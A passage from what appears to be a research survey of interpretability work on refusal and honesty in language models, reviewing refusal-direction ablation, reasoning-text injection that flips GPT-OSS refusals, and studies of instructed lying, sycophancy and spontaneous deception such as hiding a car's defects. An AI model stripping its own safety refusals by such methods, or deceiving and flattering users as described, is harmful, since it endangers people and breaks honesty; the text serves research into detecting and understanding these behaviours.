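| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal leveled off after three. Copying a single harm direction gave a share of 0.33 for refusal, at least as large as the share from copying all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a single harm signal, while moral judgment draws on much more.

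The results only partly support this conclusion. They support the claim that refusal uses little of the broader moral content, but not that harm is all it uses, because a share of 0.33 leaves two thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained by the harm direction. The difference between the two columns is also uncertain. The one confidence interval that the paper gives for a contrast of this kind runs from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling it would take about 140 pairs. The test also measured movement along internal directions rather than actual refusals, which were rare. On requests graded by how harmful the user's intent was, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% even at the most harmful level.

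### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Reblitz-Richardson also studied three other models. The last column of the table describes what refusal appears to depend on.

| Model | Refusal rate, before and after ablation | Moral accuracy, before and after | Refusal appears to depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575, 0.000 | 0.75, 0.79 | Mainly harm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.875, 0.812 | More than harm, extent unclear |
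| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900, 0.475 | 0.75, 0.604 | Broad moral content |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No clean removal | Not tested this way | Harm, from correlations only |

Llama is the clearest exception. Ablation only halved its refusals, and it made Llama misjudge seven of the 36 scenarios it had been getting right. Removing random directions of the same size had almost no effect on its accuracy. At half strength, the ablation had already lowered moral accuracy by 0.083 while the refusal rate was still 0.90. In the interchange test, moral directions carried 0.85 of the effect on Llama's refusal and 0.79 of the effect on its judgment. The two therefore seem to share most of their input, which plausibly explains why ablating refusal also impaired judgment.

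A probe still decoded moral content perfectly from the ablated Llama, even though the model's answers had gotten worse. The probe's task may be too easy to reveal any damage, however, because the probe was also perfect at every OLMo-3 training snapshot that Reblitz-Richardson tested.

On GPT-OSS, no single direction removed refusal. The best direction that kept the output coherent reversed 4% of refusals. Another reversed 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. Inserting text into the model's reasoning did change its decisions. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted text that called a harmless request harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. Text that called harmful requests harmless made it accept six of ten, and five of ten in a repeat. The inserted text could have changed the model's judgment of harmfulness itself, so this effect may not involve a separate output stage.

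Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusal is easy to remove where it depends on a narrow harm signal. OLMo-3 and Llama fit this explanation. Qwen doesn't, because ablation removed its refusals completely even though the interchange test ruled out dependence on the harm signal alone. GPT-OSS doesn't fit either if its refusals depend on harm. With such mixed results, the explanation is a guess that needs testing on more models.

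The paper has a single author and bases its main causal claim on one model, but Reblitz-Richardson registered the analysis plans in advance and released the measurements so other researchers can check the numbers. The finding that ablation removes refusal from OLMo-3 and Qwen matches what Arditi and colleagues saw in many models, but the paper's explanation of what refusal depends on has no such support yet.

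### Refusals that admit ignorance

Chat models also decline to answer when they don't know something, which is an honest report. If this behavior shares an output stage with safety refusals, removing the safety refusals might remove it too, and the model would start making things up.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four similar questions. In one set, a question asks for the phone number of a character in an invented novel, which the model can't know. Another asks for the number of a private person in the user's apartment building, which the model shouldn't give. The other two ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. The researchers used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus versions they had trained further in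 both kinds of refusal.

For each kind, Son and colleagues subtracted the activations for the answerable questions from those for the refused ones to get a direction. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, they had cosines between 0.70 and 0.79. The paper also reports that projecting each direction onto the line midway between them preserves 92 to 95% of its length. This percentage follows from the cosine $c$ as $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, so it isn't separate evidence, and even two perpendicular directions would give 71%. But a cosine of 0.7 is far higher than two unrelated directions would have in a space with thousands of dimensions.

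Probes trained on safety refusals recognized ignorance refusals with 81 to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on ignorance refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the component the two share and that ignorance refusals have more that is specific to them. Part of the gap could come from the probes' fixed cutoffs, which affect accuracy but not AUROC.

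The shared direction looks much more like an output stage than a judgment. Son and colleagues read it at the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal most clearly. Applying the model's output step to it raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The two kinds of refusal diverged sharply only in the last layers, where the words for safety refusals included "illegal" and "privacy". Adding the part specific to one kind tended to shift the model's stated reason for refusing toward that kind.

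They added directions but did not remove them, so they did not test whether ablating safety refusals also stops a model from admitting ignorance. The drop in TruthfulQA scores after ablation would fit such an effect, but the benchmark's overlap with sensitive topics could also explain it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds that safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals over missing capabilities, and that several refusal components remain after ablation. Some admissions of ignorance might therefore survive ablation.

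If the model couldn't refuse these questions, it would probably guess. When Son and colleagues trained Llama 3 on both kinds of refusal, the share of questions it declined in a trivia benchmark rose from 17% to 30%. Its wrong answers fell from 20% to 12% and its correct ones from 63% to 57%, so the added refusals had replaced guesses, some of which were right.

### Compliance as the default

A safety refusal also replaces the answer a model would otherwise give. Before chat training, models do not refuse harmful requests. Chat training teaches a model to follow instructions and to make exceptions for harmful ones. When ablation removes the exceptions, the model still follows instructions. The ablation contains no information about how to answer any particular request, and Arditi and colleagues did not need to show the models any harmful answers. The models already had the ability to write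 such answers and the tendency to do so when asked.

This default explains why such a crude intervention can work. Ablation only has to prevent the refusal, without steering the model toward a specific alternative. If a model can also refuse through other routes, as Llama and GPT-OSS seem to, removing one direction produces the default behavior only some of the time, or not at all.

There is good but indirect evidence that a model's judgment of harmfulness can still be read after refusal is removed. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models accepted harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores barely changed. Moral judgment was also intact in ablated OLMo-3, though it was tested on scenarios rather than requests. A more direct test would be to ask an ablated model whether the request it has just fulfilled could cause harm.

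Arditi and colleagues asked an ablated Qwen 72B for help breaking into a secure facility. The model replied that it could not provide scripts for illegal activities, then gave a general outline of how to break in. It may still have recognized the request as illegal and complied anyway. But the opening is also a stock refusal phrase, so it could be a remnant of the refusal rather than a sign that the model judged the request illegal.

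## Whether there is a removable step between belief and report

Ablating refusal produces compliance because a chat model follows instructions by default. Whether honesty has a similar removable step depends on what a model does by default with a fact it has computed. It might state the fact, ignore it, or do whichever the context calls for. Ablating part of the computation should have a different effect in each case.

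### Three hypotheses

The truth-stage hypothesis, the closest parallel to refusal, holds that a truthful report needs an added step that makes the answer match the belief, much as a refusal needs a step that chat training added. Without that step, a model would assert falsehoods or whatever text sounded likely.

The lie-stage hypothesis holds that a model states what it believes unless an instruction or social pressure triggers a further step that changes the answer. If so, removing that step should make the model answer truthfully.

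Under the inversion hypothesis, the model uses the same components to turn a belief into a truthful or a false answer, and the context determines whether the answer matches the belief or reverses it. Deleting those components should reduce the model to guessing in both cases.

The last two hypotheses are easy to confuse. Let $b$ be +1 for a statement that the model judges true and −1 for one it judges false, and let a positive answer $r$ mean "True". Then

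$$r_{\text{lie stage}} = b - 2\ell b \qquad\qquad r_{\text{inversion}} = s\,b$$

where $\ell$ is 1 when the model lies and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is −1 when it lies and +1 otherwise. The two formulas always give the same answers, so behavior alone can't distinguish them. But setting $\ell$ to 0 leaves $r = b$, the truth, while setting $s$ to 0 leaves $r = 0$, a guess.

| Hypothesis | Deleted part | Result with an honest prompt | Result with a lying prompt |
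|---|---|---|---|
| Truth stage | Truth-telling step | Falsehood or indifference | Falsehood or indifference |
| Lie stage | Lying step | Truth | Truth |
| Inversion | Shared step | Guessing | Guessing |

Many studies patch a component instead of deleting it, copying its activity from one run into another. Patching from an honest run into a lying one would set $\ell$ to 0 or $s$ to +1, so both hypotheses predict that the model will tell the truth. If the copied activity contains the honest answer itself, the truth-stage hypothesis predicts this too. Patching can therefore find components that matter for lying, but it can't show that removing them would leave the model honest.

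### Why a lie needs the truth and a refusal does not

A model that reliably lies about true-or-false questions needs the right answers, as Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, point out. One can also calculate how much information survives in its lies. If true and false statements are equally common and the model errs equally often on both, an answer with accuracy $p$ carries

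$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about the truth. On one set of facts, their model was right 96.2% of the time when honest and 4.4% when lying. That works out at 0.77 bits per honest answer and 0.74 bits per lie, so the lies were almost as informative as the honest answers. A model with 50% accuracy conveys nothing.

A model can write a stock refusal or a helpful answer without using its judgment of whether the request is harmful, so it can still be fluent and helpful if someone disconnects that judgment from its output. On a true-or-false question, however, the model needs its belief both to answer truthfully and to lie, so it can only guess if the belief is disconnected.

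The argument is weaker for open questions. A model could lie about the capital of Australia by naming almost any other city, without knowing that the answer is Canberra. But if an intervention makes a lying model say "Canberra", it is unlikely to have done so by luck. On true-or-false questions, an intervention that only breaks the model's ability to lie raises accuracy from near zero to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

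### Patching a lying Llama 2

Campbell and colleagues studied the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They used statements easy enough for a much smaller version to judge correctly with high confidence. The large model often put filler words before "True" but not before "False", so the researchers began its answers with phrases such as "The statement is definitely".

Each attention step has many attention heads that work in parallel. Patching all the heads in layers 19 to 23 from honest runs raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. The researchers then left one head at a time out of the patch, testing on 50 statements, and found 46 heads whose omission lowered the patched model's accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they patched only those 46, about 0.9% of the model's heads. They selected these heads using the scientific facts.

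| Topic | Honest | Lying | Lying, patched from honest | Honest, patched from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2 | 4.4 | 83.0 | 19.5 |
| Cities | 83.9 | 4.5 | 68.8 | 48.2 |
| Companies | 98.4 | 3.1 | 72.1 | 9.3 |
| Animals | 89.9 | 5.1 | 63.5 | 13.1 |
| Inventions | 81.1 | 19.7 | 40.2 | 35.4 |
| Chemical elements | 64.8 | 15.1 | 46.0 | 40.0 |

For inventions and elements, patching disrupted the lies but did not restore truthful answers. Even on scientific facts, where the patched model was right much more often (83.0%), each answer carried only 0.34 bits of information about the truth, compared with 0.74 for the original lies.

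The results also varied with the prompt. When the model was told to answer "in a lying manner" and its answer began with a different phrase, patching the same heads brought accuracy to within five points of the honest model on every topic. When it was told to answer inaccurately and its answer began with the original phrase, the patched model scored only 30 to 53%.

Patching worked in both directions, which fits the idea that these heads encode whether to report the belief or its opposite. But the honest and lying runs process the same statement, so the copied activity could also include the answer itself.

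Campbell and colleagues also fitted probes to individual heads under one instruction and tested them under the other. Before about layer 23, some probes were up to 90% accurate, but after it, many fell to as low as 10%. The later layers may still encode the truth despite this reversal, as in the game with allies and rivals. The accurate probes show that truth signals in some earlier heads work under both instructions, which Yang and colleagues could not establish from their separately fitted directions alone.

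The lie seems to be settled around a quarter of the way through the network, well before the later layers produce the answer. Attention layers before the 40th did almost nothing to favor "True" over "False" directly, and most of that contribution came from layers 45 to 75. Token positions before the final one also matter. Patching the 46 heads at the final token alone raised accuracy on scientific facts to just 8.8%, while patching them at the last 15 positions raised it to 70.4%.

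In their patching experiment, Yang and colleagues copied average activity from lying runs. Their description suggests that the average covers both true and false statements. If so, it can't contain the answer to any one statement, which helps separate the context from the answer. Patching a handful of middle-layer heads produced most of the effect on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, while patching random heads did almost nothing.

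The truth direction also rotated. Inserting the same vector for every statement can erase what the patched heads contributed to the difference between true and false statements, but it can't reverse that difference by itself. Later layers must have combined the inserted signal with information about each statement. This is good evidence that the model computes a lie from its judgment of the statement. It doesn't show whether the model uses inversion or a lie stage, because the researchers inserted a lying signal rather than deleting one.

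### Deleting heads in Llama 3.1

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) deleted components by setting their output to zero, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model to lie and then asked it open questions, such as what the capital of Australia is.

In one example, Huan and colleagues used the logit lens to find the most likely word at each layer. At the question mark, the last token of the instruction, the most likely word in late layers was the correct answer, "Canberra", although the instruction to lie had already appeared. At the template tokens, the most likely words in those layers were wrong cities, and the model answered "Melbourne". Huan and colleagues report similar patterns with other questions and prompts. This resembles refusal, where the judgment appears at the end of the request and the response forms in the template.

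Processing at the template tokens also helped cause the lies. Deleting the step after attention at these tokens, five layers at a time within roughly the first 15 layers, often made the lying model tell the truth. The same deletions had much less effect when the model had been asked for the truth. Experiments that blocked attention between positions suggest that the template tokens take in the subject of the question around layer 10 and words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12, and that the final token receives the result around layer 13.

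Huan and colleagues found the most important heads by first choosing the one whose deletion reduced lying most, then the one that reduced it most when deleted along with the first, and so on. They used questions that the model answered correctly with over 90% probability when asked plainly, and wrongly with over 90% probability when told to lie. After they deleted 12 of the model's 1,024 heads, its rate of wrong answers when told to lie fell to about its ordinary error rate.

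This is the clearest support for the lie-stage hypothesis. The researchers supplied no activity from an honest run, and the model could hardly have guessed the right answers to open questions. The facts were already in the model, and it stated them once these heads were removed.

However, the deleted heads may just carry the instruction to lie, rather than form a stage between belief and report. Deleting them would then be like deleting that instruction from the prompt, leaving the model with a plain question. This could be checked by testing whether the model, without the heads, still follows other instructions that change its answer, such as to name a country's largest city when asked for its capital.

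The greedy search could also have picked heads whose deletion stops the model from lying only on the selected questions. One piece of evidence against this is that deleting 20 heads turned an invented biography of Jeff Bezos, in which he was a line cook from New Orleans, into a largely accurate one. The paper doesn't describe a search for heads whose deletion makes an honest model state falsehoods, so its evidence for a stage that produces lies doesn't rule out another stage that produces truthful reports.

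### Deception that nobody requested

If deleting heads only hides the instruction, the result should not carry over to models that deceive without being instructed to. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) placed four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, in situations that reward deception, such as selling a car with defects the buyer doesn't know about or bluffing in a card game.

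For each sentence they tested in a model's reasoning, the researchers kept the text up to that point, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. They say a model commits to deceive when the share of deceptive continuations rises by more than 30 percentage points from one sentence to the next. Patching under 10% of a model's attention heads suppressed these commitments, and patching the heads chosen in one situation also suppressed them in others. A small set of components can therefore influence deception even when no prompt asks the model to deceive. But the patching results do not show what the models would do if those heads were missing.

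The sharp rises appeared in 58.2% of deceptive reasoning traces from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but in only 16.0% of those from GPT-OSS-20B, so there is often no single sentence at which the model switches from honesty to deception.

Merrill and Srivastava label deception from the facts of the situation, without checking what the model believes. When a model guides someone through a maze, for instance, they count any move off the shortest path as deceptive, so an honest navigation error would also be labeled deception.

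### Heads that respond to a user's mistakes

A sycophantic model may also state a falsehood without being told to lie. When a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim, it may have failed to detect the mistake, or it may encode that the claim is wrong and agree anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation using twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

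Pandey compared two tasks that used different trivia questions. In the sycophancy task, a user gives an answer and asks "Am I correct?" In the factual task, the model is asked whether a statement is true or false. For each attention head, Pandey measured how differently it behaved with right and wrong answers:

$$w = \left\lVert W_O\left(\bar v_{\text{wrong}} - \bar v_{\text{right}}\right)\right\rVert$$

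Here $\bar v$ is the head's average output in each condition, and $W_O$ converts it into what the head adds to the residual stream. Pandey ranked the heads by this length on each task and compared the tops of the two lists. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, Pandey took the top 15, roughly the square root of the total. Two random lists of 15 would share about one head, but these shared 13. Across the twelve models, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

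Pandey calls the factual task "lying", but the model doesn't lie in it. The sycophancy contrast compares wrong opinions with right ones, not agreement with disagreement. Both rankings therefore find heads that respond to whether a claim is correct. The overlap is good evidence that the models register errors even when a user makes them, but it doesn't show that the shared heads cause sycophancy.

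In tests of real instructed lying on seven models, the overlap with the sycophancy heads was lower. It ranged from 25% to 74% and was below half in five of the models.

Pandey traced the effects of individual connections between heads in two models, Gemma-2-2B and Microsoft's Phi-4. The effects on the sycophancy task correlated with those on the factual task at 0.993 in Gemma-2-2B and nearly as strongly in Phi-4. This makes it less likely that the overlap in these two models is an artifact of how Pandey ranked the heads.

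### What happened when Pandey silenced the shared heads

Setting the 13 shared attention heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised the model's agreement with wrong claims from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy on factual questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge.

This is perhaps the closest honesty research has come to refusal ablation. The model could still judge statements when asked directly but stopped correcting users, as the truth-stage hypothesis predicts.

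However, the 81% covers only wrong claims. A model that had begun to say "yes" to everyone would show the same rise, so the agreement rate for correct claims is needed for comparison. Gemma may have developed such a bias, because one end of the shared direction favors words such as "none" and "neither", and the other favors "yes" and "agreed". Removing the direction could remove a tendency to say "no". The factual test uses "True" or "False" answers, so it might not detect the change.

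Gemma's factual accuracy is also modest, at 0.69. Suppose the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, and guesses are right half the time. Then $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.69$, so $k = 0.38$. If the sycophancy questions are similarly hard, some of the agreement may reflect ignorance. Showing that the model knew better would require limiting the test to claims it judges correctly without pressure.

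Pandey gives two more cases of preserved accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B went from 68.5% to 67.5%, which supports the claim. Qwen3-8B stayed at 50%, but this is probably chance level. The factual contrast uses equal numbers of true and false statements, and if the accuracy test does too, a model that always answers "True" would score 50%. In that case, Qwen3-8B had no accuracy above chance to lose, so its unchanged score doesn't show whether silencing the heads preserved its knowledge.

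A probe trained on Qwen3-8B's sycophancy activations separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.85, so the model did encode the difference. Its answers did not reflect that difference even before the intervention.

Silencing the shared heads also had the opposite effect in Qwen3-8B, where it lowered agreement with wrong claims from 100% to 39%. If the heads only signaled that a claim was wrong, silencing them should not have made the model disagree more. Pandey acknowledges that the direction of the effect varies and suggests that it may depend on each model's starting balance. If so, the heads seem less like a stage for honest reporting and more like one influence on a yes-or-no answer.

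Pandey also deleted all the attention heads and then restored the shared ones, most important first. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads returned agreement to its usual level. In Phi-4, restoring one produced 41% agreement, compared with 1% in the intact model. Pandey takes this as evidence that the heads suffice for sycophancy. But in Gemma, deleting the shared heads from an otherwise intact model also increased agreement. A model with nearly all its attention heads removed can barely use the prompt, so its "yes" may have little to do with the user's claim.

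### Larger models and the effect of training

Silencing the shared heads no longer worked at the scale of Llama-3.1-70B. When Pandey replaced the output of 57 shared heads with their average, agreement rose by 3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −10 to 17. Patching the heads from runs with correct claims restored about 13% of the difference between correct and wrong claims, so the heads carry relevant information, but the model didn't depend on them.

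Pandey attributes the ablation's failure to redundancy, meaning that other components perform the same function. This is plausible, but the ablation would also fail if the shared heads played only a minor role, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Removing a direction from the whole residual stream, as Arditi and colleagues did to remove refusal, worked better. It raised agreement by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B. Interpreting these results, especially the 100%, also requires knowing how often the models agreed with correct claims.

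Pandey also looked for signs that the models compute the right answer and later override it. Pandey used the logit lens to score the answer at each layer, then compared the average score when the model resisted a wrong claim with the average when it agreed. The gap between these averages peaked in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B at more than twice its final size, but Llama-3.1-70B had no such peak.

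Pandey interprets the peak as an override. But if the model computed the right answer in both cases and overrode it only when it agreed, the gap should be small in the middle layers and grow later. The peak may instead mean that the cases already differed by the middle layers.

Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B provided a natural experiment because, according to Pandey, the two models share base weights and differ only in later training.

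| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong claims | 39% | 3.5% |
| Shared heads among the top 72 | 57 | 51 |
| Rise in agreement after removing the sycophancy direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

The newer model agreed with fewer wrong claims to begin with, so its agreement had more room to rise, but that doesn't explain all of its larger increase. The ablation produced 17% of the possible increase in the older model and 28% in the newer one. Even after ablation, the newer model agreed with only 30.5% of wrong claims, less than the older model did before ablation. The update therefore seems to have changed more than this one direction.

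Pandey also trained two smaller models against sycophancy with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The pairs included correct claims as well as wrong ones, so the models could not succeed by always disagreeing. Agreement with wrong claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. As a control, Pandey trained the same two models on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled.

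Probes fitted on sycophancy prompts separated true from false statements about as well after the training as before. Their AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma, where it was already rather low.

In another pair of models, the same kind of training made sycophancy 3.6 times as common, and the similarity between the two head rankings again barely changed. Training can therefore raise or lower how often a model agrees while its response to errors stays about the same. Similarly, the fine-tuned models stopped refusing but still encoded requests as harmful. The result supports a separation between judgment and report, though it doesn't show that one removable step connects them.

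### How heads can be shared while directions differ

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, reached a different conclusion in experiments on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They asked the model a question, expressed doubt about its answer, and checked whether it abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Requiring the first answer to be correct makes this a better check on what the model knows than a rate over all questions.

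A probe was trained on each attention head to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it did not. Steering the heads with the most accurate probes away from giving in reduced the share of correct answers that the models abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Part of the Llama result may not be specific to sycophancy, since steering along random directions also lowered Llama's rate, to 42.7%.

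Genadi and colleagues then steered Gemma along a truth direction from earlier work. The model answered more accurately both before and after the user expressed doubt, but it gave in about as often as without steering. Steering against sycophancy made the model give in less often and barely changed its accuracy on the first answer.

The cosine similarity between the two directions, computed within each head, averaged −0.22. The negative sign makes sense because one direction points toward the truth and the other toward abandoning it, but the relationship is weak. The two directions shared about a third of their 32 most important heads.

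The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the same head can matter for two tasks but add a different vector in each. Suppose a wrong claim changes a head's output by (3, 0) in one task and by (0, 3) in the other. Both changes have length 3, so the head ranks equally high on both of Pandey's lists, but their cosine is 0. Deleting the head removes both changes, while removing the first direction leaves the second intact. We therefore can't infer a shared direction from a shared head, or separate heads from a low cosine.

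Pandey found that many of the same heads ranked highly when users gave opinions on matters without a correct answer, but the opinion direction had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14 with the factual one. In six models, the average cosine similarity between what the top heads added for sycophancy and for factual errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, so the signals are related, though in most of the six some individual heads had negative values.

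Pandey attributes the weaker overlap in Genadi and colleagues' study to differences in prompt format. That may be part of the explanation, but the studies also define sycophancy differently. Pandey's direction separates wrong claims from right ones, so it should resemble a truth direction. Genadi and colleagues look for a direction that separates cases where the model gives in from cases where it holds firm. Models often apologize when they give in, so these probes may partly detect the apology.

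In their experiment, steering Gemma toward the truth made it more accurate but no more resistant to pressure, a result that is harder to explain away. If the model gave in only because its signal for the truth was too weak, steering should also have helped it keep its correct answers. Whether it keeps a correct answer therefore seems to depend on something other than the strength of that signal.

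## Whether the results hold beyond the test prompts

Most experiments so far used short factual statements, explicit instructions to lie, or plainly harmful requests. In ordinary use, a model may instead flatter a user, deceive someone because the situation rewards it, or be asked to carry out a harmful task with software. If the judgment and the output stage are separate, researchers should be able to find the same judgment in these settings too.

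### Which lies a truth probe can detect

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four. Some probes also worked on older tests in which a model lies about insider trading, underperforms on purpose or lies while playing a role.

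The same probes almost completely failed on two other datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

One of these covers sycophancy. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. They counted the response as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. They paired each lie with a case that had the same question and claimed expertise, but in which the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its own.

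However, the model may have revised its judgment rather than lied, since disagreement from someone with a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence that its first answer to a hard question was wrong. In that case, a truth probe should not flag the new answer. Probes trained on the sycophancy data itself scored above 0.95, so the model clearly encodes whether it has given in, but this doesn't show whether it represents its new answer as false.

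Chat training seems to explain part of the failure. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on plain statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy before chat training and 0.62 after it. Even 0.74 is weak, so the failure must have other causes too.

In the other dataset, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. Ying and colleagues call this expectation-inverted lying and label the true statements as lies because they go against the user's instruction. The researchers supplied the statements, so it is a stretch to say the model lied.

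With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked compliance with the prompt would score near 1. A score of 0.55 fits neither. Swapping the labels gives 0.45 for literal truth, so the probes could barely tell true statements from false ones after a prompt about dishonesty. A probe trained on this dataset separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the information was still there, but the rule that worked on plain statements no longer worked here.

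### What a probe for every dataset reads

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it performed well on each of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes had failed to find it. They propose a spectrum of directions, some of which work for every kind of truth, some for a few kinds, and some for only one.

The general direction can't track literal truth, though, because it has to rank true statements above false ones in the plain data and below them in the expectation-inverted data. It also can't simply track what the user wants to hear, because in the sycophancy data the user wants agreement, and agreement counts as a lie. A linear probe could succeed on all of these datasets by adding up several cues, each of which matters in only some of them. A joint probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the model has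 a single internal variable for truth.

Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosines are a poor guide to whether one probe will work where another does. They used a version that takes account of how much the activations vary in each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This version predicted transfer with $R^2$ = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Its success isn't very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

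The ordinary and adjusted cosines can differ greatly. Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. But if the activations vary only in the first coordinate, the probes rank every example identically and the adjusted cosine is 1. The low cosines between harmfulness and refusal directions, and between truth directions under different instructions, may therefore understate how similarly those directions sort real prompts.

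### A readable belief that the answer may not use

To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P_{\text{steered}}(\text{correct})}{P_{\text{steered}}(\text{wrong})} - \log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

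The domain-specific directions had an average effect of +0.05, which raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction had an effect of −0.07, which lowered those odds by about 7%. Both effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model was already confident in the correct answer, and minimal when it favored the wrong one. Ying and colleagues call the effects modest because steering changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

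They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. This can't be quite right for the directions they tested, because their method removes the general directions before looking for specific ones, so the two sets are at right angles. Another of their explanations is more convincing, namely that the general direction also had to fit the sycophancy data, and steering along the direction specific to sycophancy hurt factual answers even more.

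If the pattern holds, a probe could read a model's belief accurately from one signal while the model's report depends on another. Removing the readable signal would leave the report unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that honesty has no removable stage. The heads that Pandey silenced in Llama-3.1-70B may be a similar case, since they carried information about errors, but the answers hardly depended on that information. However, the model wasn't lying in this steering test, so the test doesn't show which signal a lie would use.

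### Deception without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt stated a fact, and then a user asked about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. To test spontaneous deception, others gave it an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. GPT-4.1 Mini rated the steered responses for deception from 0 to 100.

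The model's representations of spontaneous and instructed deception overlapped while it was responding. At layer 35, their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Probes trained on spontaneous deception recognized instructed deception with 98% accuracy, but probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89% on spontaneous deception. When probes also had to name the type of deception, those trained on instructed cases recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Instructed lies therefore seem to be worse training data for a detector than spontaneous ones, although they supply most of the evidence in this field.

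Luikham then subtracted each direction at layers 19 to 32 while the model wrote its response. The table gives the average deception score.

| Situation | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to fabricate | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Incentive to omit | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Told to fabricate | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Told to omit | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

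On prompts with only an incentive to fabricate, adding the instructed direction instead raised the average score from 6.2 to 84.8, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9.

The model rarely fabricated without being instructed to, so Luikham examined those cases separately. Subtracting the instructed direction brought 96.55% of them below a score of 50, and subtracting the spontaneous direction did so for 86.2%. These rates match 28 and 25 cases out of 29. Subtracting random directions did so for 35% on average, so almost any disturbance removed about a third of the fabrications.

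These results are relevant to the lie-stage hypothesis because the spontaneous prompts contained no instruction to lie, so the steering could not have worked by hiding one. However, subtracting a vector can push the model toward honesty instead of just removing a step, so the inversion hypothesis predicts the same result. A response could also get a low fabrication score by omitting the fact. And because every prompt stated the fact, the model could have copied it from the prompt, regardless of how the steering affected its own judgment.

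The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt. A probe at that position detected spontaneous deception with 53% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Here too, probing worked best in a different place from the one that gave the best steering directions.

### Harmful requests to models that can act

A natural way to test refusal in a new setting is to give the model tools, software functions it can call to send a message or change a file. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests with and without tools. The table shows refusal rates in percent and, in the last column, the AUROC of a harmfulness direction that the researchers computed from conversations and applied to the prompts with tools.

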